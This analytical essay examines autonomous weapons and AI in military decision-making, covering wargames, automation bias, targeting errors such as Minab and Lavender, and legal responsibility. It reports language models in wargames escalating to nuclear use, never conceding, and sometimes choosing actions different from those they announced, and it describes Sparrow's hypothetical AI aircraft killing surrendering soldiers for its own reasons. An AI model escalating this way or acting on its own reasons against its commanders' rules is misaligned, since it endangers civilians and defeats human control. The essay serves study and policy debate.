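In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared how human experts and language models played the same wargame. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams. In the scenario, an American carrier group meets a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Each team first recommended a response and set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The teams then learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. They had to choose what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the game, 80 times for each set-up.

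The results were mixed, although later writers have summarised them as showing that machines are more aggressive. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did; for GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets automatically.

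When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the instructions, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often, even though the last priority was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to the first, protecting American lives. Telling the models that the players were all pacifists or all "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

Lamparth and colleagues told some teams of human players that the AI weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and found no effect on the teams' recommendations. With only about 24 teams in each group, they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result gives little support to the hope that commanders will write stricter rules for less reliable weapons.

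A newer experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), used stronger models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. In each turn, the two opposing models each predicted the other's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had committed.

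At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When a model took a nuclear step, including a threat, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. In the feedback model, the response factor was usually one or more, and nothing the players did lowered it for long.

Payne also built accidents into the game. The program sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one, and told only that model that the change was an accident. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, and an accident escalated each to all-out war. Accidents did the most damage when the crisis was already severe. But Payne decided how often they happened, so the game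 doesn't show how common they would be in reality.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In games without one, its median peak was 175, about the level of nuclear posturing, on a scale that ended at 1,000, and it lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, its median peak rose to 900 and it won six of eight games. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

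### What the games can show about weapons

The software in an attack drone has little in common with these language models. It classifies objects in camera images, tracks them and allocates targets by a formula. It does not assess a rival's credibility, and its training data does not include Cold War books about nuclear strategy. A language model's use of nuclear weapons in a game is therefore almost no evidence of how two swarms would interact.

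The experiments are more relevant to software that advises commanders. If a staff asks a language model for options in a crisis, a model that tends never to suggest a concession could influence the decision even though people make it. But Payne's experiments had no human players, so they do not show that officers would have been more restrained in the same game. The game also had winners and losers, and some scenarios included a warning that the players' opportunity might not return, which would probably encourage people to take risks too.

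GPT-5.2's change under deadlines suggests that a weapon that learns from data may behave differently in conditions its testers left out, even if it was restrained in the tests they ran.

None of these experiments measured speed. The models took turns, and no supervisor was trying to stop them. To test for a flash war, engineers would have to run two separately designed sets of combat software against each other, vary the rules and delays, and record the response factor and the time a supervisor needed to intervene. There is no good public evidence from such a test.

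### When the lost aircraft has no crew

Drones might make escalation less likely, because losing one kills no one. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He put national security professionals through crises that differed only in whether the enemy shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who lost a drone retaliated less, and he found the same pattern in survey experiments.

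In real incidents, states have mostly retaliated less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a drone, probably Russian, near its border with Syria. Russia denied that it was missing one and did nothing. In November Turkey shot down a Russian bomber in the same border area, and one of the two crew members died. Russia imposed economic sanctions on Turkey and sent advanced air-defence missiles to Syria.

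In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Donald Trump prepared air strikes in response, then called them off. He said he had learned that the strikes would kill about 150 people, which was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone.

In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and Iran did not retaliate for the loss. But Israel also bombed the vehicle that had controlled the drone. Syrian air defences then brought down one of the Israeli jets, and Israel attacked about a dozen more targets. Israel responded much more strongly to losing the jet than Iran did to losing the drone, but the drone's flight had started the fighting.

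These cases suggest that the response factor is lower when only machines are lost, but there is reason not to rely on that too heavily. Governments that expect restraint may shoot at drones more often, and each incident is another chance for something to go wrong. China's players took that risk in the RAND game and lost a submarine.

More importantly, the restraint came from people. Trump weighed the loss of a drone against 150 lives and decided that retaliating would be wrong. Software would make that judgment only if its designers had programmed it to treat the loss of a drone as less serious than the loss of lives. They could do so quite easily, for example by barring automatic attacks on crewed targets in response to the loss of a drone. Without such a rule, an automated system could retaliate for a lost drone as if a crew had died, because no person would be there to recognise the difference.

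### Petrov's decision

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the usual example of a person who stopped a machine from starting a war. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty when the early-warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and he had what he called a "funny feeling" about the alarm. He correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had set off the satellites' missile sensors.

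If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might not have retaliated, though popular accounts often claim they almost certainly would have. He could not launch anything himself, and they could have waited for other evidence. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no decision to use nuclear weapons could rest on a single source, and that ground radars would have had to confirm the launch. But Russia had an interest in making its system look safe, and Soviet leaders in 1983 were unusually afraid of a surprise attack. Petrov certainly removed a danger, but nobody can say how great it was.

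Petrov's case also supports human judgement more than it supports delay, because he used knowledge the system lacked about how the United States would probably attack. A program could have reached the same answer if its designers had included a rule that five missiles are too few for a real attack, but a person can reach it without anyone having thought of the rule beforehand. Scharre makes the related point that engineers have no data from real surprise attacks to train an AI system to recognise one.

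People can also make warnings less reliable. Scharre describes a Soviet computer system of the 1980s meant to estimate how likely an American attack was from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The KGB judged its officers by how much information they sent in, so the officers filled the system with worthless reports.

More time to decide does not guarantee peace. In 1914 European governments had more than a month between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and the outbreak of general war, and they used much of it to issue ultimatums and mobilise. Delay helps most when the first report is wrong and better evidence is coming. In the 1983 Soviet false alarm, ground radars would have shown within minutes whether missiles were approaching. In a clash between swarms, a few minutes might likewise be enough to learn that two drones had collided by accident, provided the counterattack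 had not already begun.

### Whether armed forces would give up the delay

Some scholars doubt that governments would let machines control escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that leaders dislike limiting their own options, and that armed forces want weapons that work and remain under their control. AI could also give people more time to think by detecting an attack sooner. The article acknowledges that there is not yet good evidence to settle the question. It predicts that governments will take the greatest risks with automation if they fear that an enemy could destroy their nuclear forces before they could retaliate.

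James Johnson (2020), in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, is more pessimistic. He argues that even software that only advises commanders would be destabilising if it replaced human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. Scharre worries about competition. He quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions, but faster.

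The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with Perimeter, a system meant for use after an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. But even a government that feared losing its leaders within minutes seems to have left the final decision to launch to people.

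That caution may not extend to ordinary drones. Leaders keep tight control of nuclear weapons because a single mistaken launch could destroy a country. A mistaken shot by a patrol drone looks like a small enough risk for a junior commander to accept, but if the response factor is above one, even a small first shot can escalate.

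## Can people review decisions made at machine speed?

If a person had to approve every attack, a patrol drone could not fire a mistaken first shot by itself. Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that approval takes time, and that a force that waits for it will lose to one that doesn't. They are right about some weapons, mainly missile defences. In most other attacks, a single approval takes too little time to matter, and the harder problem is that a few people would have to give hundreds of approvals at once.

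### When waiting loses the fight

If two missile batteries detect each other at the same moment, and a missile takes 20 seconds to fly between them, a side whose software fires after 2 seconds hits the other at 22 seconds. Officers on the other side can still fire in time if they take 15 seconds to approve a launch, but not if they take 30, because their battery will already have been destroyed. The slower side loses its chance to fire back only if its decision takes longer than the faster side's decision and the missile's flight combined.

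Most drones fly too slowly for the time human approval takes to matter much. A drone that travels at 100 kilometres an hour needs 18 minutes to reach a target 30 kilometres away, and a 30-second approval adds less than 3% to that.

Advocates have better arguments for automating drones. If a jammer cuts the link, nobody can approve an attack, however quickly they decide. A rocket launcher may drive under trees while an operator is still studying the picture. And a government that prefers human approval may drop it once a rival has done so. Scharre told Rodriguez that what works on the battlefield will determine how far armed forces automate, whatever their officers prefer. The change could be quick. As Tan points out, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A government could end human approval for such weapons with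 an order.

### The American targeting doctrine

The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 states that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, because of the speed of combat and adversaries' progress in AI. It also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the same document warns that relying exclusively on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply any. It also tells forces not to depend too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that it "is not a replacement for human thinking". The Pentagon has not published the doctrine, so outsiders cannot judge how far these warnings would restrain a commander.

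A Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions also said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The automatic guns on American warships do both, which is hard to reconcile with that statement unless the official did not count their software as AI. Anthropic, which supplies AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, had already fallen out with the department because it insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

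### Defences that fire automatically

Armed forces have had automatic air and missile defences, such as the close-in guns on warships, since at least the 1980s. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 83 seconds after the ship's radar detects it 25 kilometres away. A gun with a range of 2 kilometres has less than seven seconds to hit it. These defences are automatic because no sailor could assess and approve each burst in that time, especially with missiles coming from several directions.

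In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew noticed the missiles only seconds before the first one hit, and had left the ship's automatic gun on standby. The ship's superstructure may have blocked the gun's line of fire anyway, but on standby the gun needed a command to fire, and the crew had no time to give one.

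Speed is only one reason why automatic fire is acceptable for a warship's missile-defense gun. The target is usually a missile with nobody on board, and few civilian objects fly straight at a warship that fast. The gun has a short range, and a sailor who knows what is nearby can turn it off. Firing by mistake usually just wastes ammunition, while failing to stop a missile can sink the ship. A drone that searches a province for trucks has none of these advantages.

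Although these defences are old, Scharre notes that armed forces have seldom used their automatic modes in war. There have also been accidents. In February 1991 the gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, set to engage automatically, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse missiles. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

Automatic fire cannot stop a weapon that the defence never detects. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that American and allied forces intercepted most of the weapons Iran fired in those hours, but nobody detected this drone. A soldier who survived said the post had no dedicated protection against drones. Better sensors and stronger roofs would have helped more than a faster decision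 to fire.

### Ten supervisors and 500 drones

Human approval becomes impractical when many drones find targets at once. If 500 drones each present one target within two minutes and ten people supervise them, each person must make 50 decisions in 120 seconds. That leaves 2.4 seconds per decision, hardly enough to look at a picture before pressing a button.

| Time per decision | Decisions ten people can make in two minutes | People needed for all 500 |
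|---|---|---|
| 2.4 seconds | 500 | 10 |
| 5 seconds | 240 | 21 |
| 10 seconds | 120 | 42 |
| 30 seconds | 40 | 125 |

A shortage of review time weakens a force whose supervisors are in the loop and reduces human control over one whose supervisors are on the loop. If ten people supervise 500 drones and have two minutes to review targets at 30 seconds each, they can review at most 40. If they are in the loop, each attack needs their approval, so the other 460 drones hold fire. If they are on the loop, attacks go ahead unless they object, so the other 460 proceed without review.

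Armed forces can reduce the number of decisions that people have to review. One person could approve an attack on a column of 50 tanks as a single decision, since the tanks are together and plainly military. Software could also pass only its doubtful cases to supervisors, but they would then never see the errors it made with high confidence.

Spreading the decisions over a longer period would help more. If the drones circled for 25 minutes, ten people could spend 30 seconds on each target, and the drones could still strike together afterwards. This works only while the radio links hold, the drones have enough fuel, and the targets stay in view, so it suits ships better than soldiers running between trees. The enemy could also shoot at the drones while they circle.

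### Experiments on automation bias

Giving people more time helps only if they use it to check the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft, and had to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as an AI algorithm in some rounds and a human analyst in others, and as either well tested or still in testing.

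Participants with little knowledge or experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with moderate experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity makes people overconfident in AI and that greater familiarity corrects this.

The experiment is weaker evidence of bias than this suggests. Its main measure counts every changed answer alike, even when a person sensibly corrects a wrong answer after good advice. The task was also too hard for most people, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to advice. Even in the practice rounds, with no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing.

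Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young civilians with some university education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, and the civilians in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that the chance of following wrong advice was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

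Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably inflated. The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520 trials. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all of these, even those in which the AI confirmed a cadet's correct answer. Cadets who kept that answer would then have counted as rejecting the advice.

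The gap between cadets and civilians is encouraging, and it remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for performance in the practice rounds, but they cannot say whether training caused it. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, and nobody was tired, frightened or responsible for a real death. More importantly, the experiment tested only whether people accept bad advice, not whether they fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm.

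People may be worse at checking machines that are usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review, which found that people made more such errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a swarm's software is right about 98% of its targets, each of the ten supervisors above will see an average of one error in 50 cases, and a supervisor who approves every target without checking will be right in the other 49.

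Commanders may come to see careful supervisors as a nuisance. Of the 500 targets, ten are wrong. If the supervisors catch half of these errors but also reject 5% of the correct targets, they prevent five wrongful attacks and block about 25 legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the wrongful attacks would have hit, and a commander in battle may be a poor judge of that.

### The Patriot shootdowns and the USS Vincennes

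In 2003 American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March the software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and both crew members died. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 after the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and the pilot died.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. The Patriots' tracking and the system that identifies friendly aircraft both went wrong, and established practice favoured the automated settings. The British inquiry found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The crew members were humans in the loop and had 25 times as long as the supervisors in the swarm example, but they had little information except the machine's label.

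The Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software, which made sense for a heavy missile attack. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to result in a death. An automatic defence that suits a warship under heavy attack can be dangerous where most of the aircraft overhead are friendly.

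Human review can add errors as well as remove them, even when the machine is right. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code while crew members, under great stress, reported that it was descending towards them.

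### Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the best-known case of people reviewing a machine's suggestions in bulk. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, software that scores people by how closely their data resemble those of known militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people, that about 10% of its identifications were wrong, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

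Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post report, think the claim that reviews lasted only seconds is probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders demanded under their rules of engagement. The dispute matters less for the argument from speed than it may seem, because most people on such a list were not about to fire a missile, so reviewers faced no deadline like the ship's seven seconds. One officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and 20 officers could spend ten minutes on each name in about 308 hours apiece, or eight working weeks.

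The officers' superiors made the important decision before any individual review, whether they chose to keep reviews brief, as the officers say, or chose how much doubt to tolerate, as Kahn and colleagues argue. An army that accepts a 10% error rate for 37,000 people accepts about 3,700 mistaken identifications. Even careful reviewers can prevent these mistakes only if they have information the software lacks.

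### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The public evidence about AI's role is much weaker than the evidence about the strike, though many accounts blame AI.

Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from a neighbouring military base, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found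 "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike on the school and another that day were war crimes. This standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, and the finding is not binding. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

The Pentagon's own inquiry is known only through anonymous officials, who said the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut its teams of such specialists by roughly 90%, and the team at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one.

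The allegations about AI concern Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 data sources for planners and commanders. The officials said Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes, and that some staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

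Nothing in these accounts shows that AI decided to attack the school, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point. The site was already mislabeled when it was entered into Maven, which included it among the recommended targets for the first day. The software may therefore have helped to give it priority, but people approved the strike. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. "Semi-autonomous" may describe the planning, but it does not describe the missile, because a Tomahawk flies to a location that people have chosen.

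Outdated records caused similar disasters before AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases they checked did not contain the embassy's current address.

If the officials are right, AI probably contributed by letting planners prepare more targets than people could properly examine, and by giving some of them false confidence that errors would show up by themselves. That false confidence would be a form of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not test, in which people do nothing because the machine gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues report that even before the war, an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. A smaller staff also means that far fewer people see each target.

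The speed was largely a choice in this case too. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, to paralyse Iran before it could respond. Surprise required fast strikes once the war began, but planners could have checked fixed buildings beforehand. At half an hour per target, 20 analysts would have needed 25 hours each to check 1,000 targets, or about three working days.

Global Security Review defends the American system on the grounds that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders make the final decision. That description is fair, but several reviewers who rely on the same wrong record give little more protection than one. AI might help by consulting other records. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that look for signs that a target is invalid, and a person familiar with the work said the tools had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting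 experts propose automatic checks against public maps. These checks could prevent another Minab, as long as planners still examine a target themselves when the checks find no problem.

The inquiry's report could settle several of these questions, but in October advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were planning to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Defence bills in both houses of Congress included provisions to compel its release.

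### What would make human control meaningful?

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to rule out arrangements in which a person presses a button without understanding what will follow. Governments have avoided committing to it. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, contrasts the American directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Britain's "appropriate human oversight". Because both say "appropriate", an armed force can require less review for a ship's gun than for an air strike on a town, which is sensible, but it can also decide for itself how much review is enough.

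*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a rule that is easier to measure. Congress would require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. In the swarm example, this would raise the number of supervisors from ten to 21. It would prevent the most mechanical kind of approval and make semi-autonomous operation the norm.

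Five seconds is still a short time to judge a target. Horowitz and Kahn gave people 7 or 10 seconds to compare three features of an aircraft. The Patriot crew had a minute, and the planners of the Minab strike had longer. A supervisor also needs information independent of the machine's conclusion, and permission to refuse without proving the machine wrong. A minimum review time is easy to write into law and to check in a log, but it does not guarantee that the supervisor has either.

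### Judging before launch

A commander who cannot review each attack can restrict what the weapon may do before launching it. The main limits are the area it may search, the time it stays active, and the types of target it may strike. For example, a commander might send drones into a stretch of desert for 30 minutes to attack only vehicles that carry air-defence radars. The commander judges the situation as a whole before launch, and can take hours to do so.

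Limits on time, area and targets can reduce mistakes a good deal. Suppose a search area contains 20 civilian trucks, another ten drive in every hour, and the software wrongly attacks 2% of those it encounters. In a 30-minute mission, it encounters 25 trucks and makes one wrongful attack every two missions on average. In a 24-hour mission, it encounters 260 and makes about five wrongful attacks. Confining the 30-minute mission to a quarter of the area lowers the average to about one wrongful attack every eight missions. Restricting the targets to radars or warships should lower it much further, because few civilian objects resemble them.

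The main objection is that circumstances change after launch. A bus may stop beside the radar, the crew may try to surrender, or the two governments may agree to a ceasefire. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military, but they cannot recall a drone that has lost its communications link.

The risk that a decision made in advance becomes wrong depends mostly on how long the mission lasts. If there is a 0.1% chance each hour of a change that would make the mission wrong, the risk is about 0.05% over 30 minutes and 51% over 30 days. Advance judgement is therefore reasonable for a short attack but very weak for a swarm that patrols for months. A timer that shuts the weapon down is one of the most useful limits because it works even when communications are jammed.

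Limits set in advance also depend on what the commander knows at the time. If planners had drawn a search area around the supposed military site at Minab, the school would have been inside it. A short timer would not have helped, because the error was years old and nothing at the site had changed after launch.

An enemy who learns the limits can keep vehicles just outside the search area or hide them until the timer runs out. Commanders can vary the limits between missions, but loosening any limit to catch more targets also puts more civilians at risk.

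The sea is the easiest place to set useful limits. In the outer layer of Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan for Taiwan, drones would attack ships 40 to 80 kilometres offshore. If an invasion fleet had sailed and merchant ships had left, a commander could open that zone for an hour and reasonably expect few civilians in it. During a blockade, the same order would put merchant ships at risk.

Short-lived permissions can weaken deterrence, because someone must be alive and in contact with the launch crews to give them. An attacker who destroyed the headquarters first might keep the whole swarm on the ground. A government could guard against that by letting many local commanders open the zone themselves, but any of them could then open it by mistake.

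## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people?

If a commander sends a swarm into the wrong area, the mistake is clearly the commander's, but responsibility is much harder to assign when everyone followed the procedures and the weapon still killed the wrong people.

Suppose an army uses 30 drones to hunt mobile rocket launchers. On Monday the manufacturer installs an update that helps the drones recognise launchers under camouflage nets, and the drones pass the usual tests. On Thursday a commander orders the swarm to search a square ten kilometres wide for an hour, and an operator launches it. An ambulance drives through the area with a stretcher and a tarpaulin on its roof. The drones classify the ambulance as a launcher and destroy it, killing the driver, a paramedic and a patient.

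These deaths fall into a responsibility gap if it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for them. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for harm done by machines whose makers cannot foresee their behaviour. McDougall (2019) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* that others have used the idea to justify banning or restricting autonomous weapons. Anews reported that the UN human rights office raised concerns about accountability before treaty talks in November 2026.

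### The operator and the commander

Deliberately attacking an ambulance is a war crime, but a prosecutor has to prove what the accused was thinking. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires "intent and knowledge". The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events, which the court's judges have read as near certainty. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, meaning the accused knew of the risk and took it anyway, but not ordinary carelessness.

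The operator expected the drones to attack launchers, so they did not intend to hit an ambulance, unless they saw a red cross on the video and let the attack continue. An operator who approved the target in two seconds because it was labeled "launcher" on the screen showed automation bias, and was probably careless but not a war criminal. The army might blame the operator anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, just as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

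A commander who knew the update had failed a test would be reckless, but the International Criminal Court still might not convict. Suppose each mission has a 2% chance of destroying a civilian vehicle. A commander who orders 200 missions can be 98% sure that at least one will do so, but can't be nearly certain that any particular mission will. Courts normally judge each attack separately.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit if they had effective control over those subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits drones badly because a drone cannot commit a crime or suffer punishment. The knowledge requirement is another obstacle. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that knowing what a system can do does not mean a commander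 should have known what it would do. A machine that acts within seconds may give no warning, and the delay between the order and the attack lets the commander deny knowing the details.

All 30 drones run the same software, so any of them could repeat the first error. If they destroyed a second ambulance, a commander who had launched them again without finding the cause would be much easier to convict of recklessness, but only if someone had reported the first error.

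National law can punish some carelessness that international law does not. Many countries punish negligent killing. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires new tests after software changes, so an officer who skipped them could face a court martial. Some lawyers want to make negligence a war crime. Critics reply that fatal accidents are so common in war that nearly every commander would be a criminal.

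### The programmer and the manufacturer

A programmer who deliberately made the drones attack ambulances would be a war criminal. In the invented case, the programmer only tried to improve the detection of launchers. Other people labelled the training pictures, set the confidence threshold and designed the tests, so it may be impossible to trace the error to any one person. War crimes law also covers only conduct connected with an armed conflict. Monday's update would qualify, but much of the older code may have been written in peacetime.

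The victims' families could try to sue the manufacturer. The law blog Rethinking SLIC points out that civil claims do not require criminal intent, so negligence could be enough. But the philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, that "you don't really have liability in war", although the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product.

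American case law largely supports Asaro. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that only it knew about. Neural networks might weaken this defence. The government can specify that the software must detect 95% of launchers, but it does not specify the millions of numbers inside the network, so the families could argue that the government never approved the faulty design.

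They would face another obstacle if the ambulance was in a war zone. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992, partly because it found the companies owed no duty of care to people the armed forces had targeted. American courts have since disagreed about how far contractors' protection extends.

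### The state

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. International law treats the conduct of the armed forces as the state's own, whether a person or a program selected the target. The state must still have broken a rule, and governments disagree about whether harm caused by a malfunction can be a violation. According to SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, the United States says that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of [international humanitarian law] as such". Switzerland says that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those that result from malfunctions.

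The dispute is about how much care the law requires. Attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and some experts judge this by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. The army probably took too little care if it never tested the update on ambulances, but it may have broken no rule if it tested thoroughly and was unlucky. The law also sets no minimum accuracy for weapons. SIPRI asks, without answering, whether a weapon that misidentifies its target 5% of the time is indiscriminate.

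Even when a state has clearly broken the law, the victims' families may get no compensation. Foreign states are generally immune from suits in national courts over what their armed forces do in war, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2012. The families' own government can bring a case before that court only if the other state has accepted the court's jurisdiction. Iran brought a case there in 1989 over the airliner the United States had shot down, and the United States challenged the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting fault.

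### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gives the best-known argument that a responsibility gap makes autonomous weapons wrong to use. In his example, an aircraft controlled by advanced AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not misidentified them. It acts for reasons of its own, perhaps to avoid the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow argues as follows:

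1. A war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. To kill people without anyone taking responsibility is to treat them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer. They may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and a machine that learns can act in ways they neither intended nor predicted. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
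3. The commander cannot fairly answer either. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, but a shell does not choose its target. The more the machine really chooses, the less the officer controls the result.
4. The machine cannot answer, because punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer, and Sparrow doubts that a machine could suffer in a way that mattered morally.
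5. Nobody can therefore answer for the deaths, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control fully but too immature to bear the blame themselves. He accepts that wars always include some accidents that are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

Sparrow's argument hardly applies to today's drones. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The drones that destroyed the ambulance wrongly matched an image to a pattern that people had trained them to find, and had no reasons of their own. That makes them much more like a stray shell than a child soldier, although an artillery officer usually has a better idea of where a stray shell might land.

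### Who could answer instead

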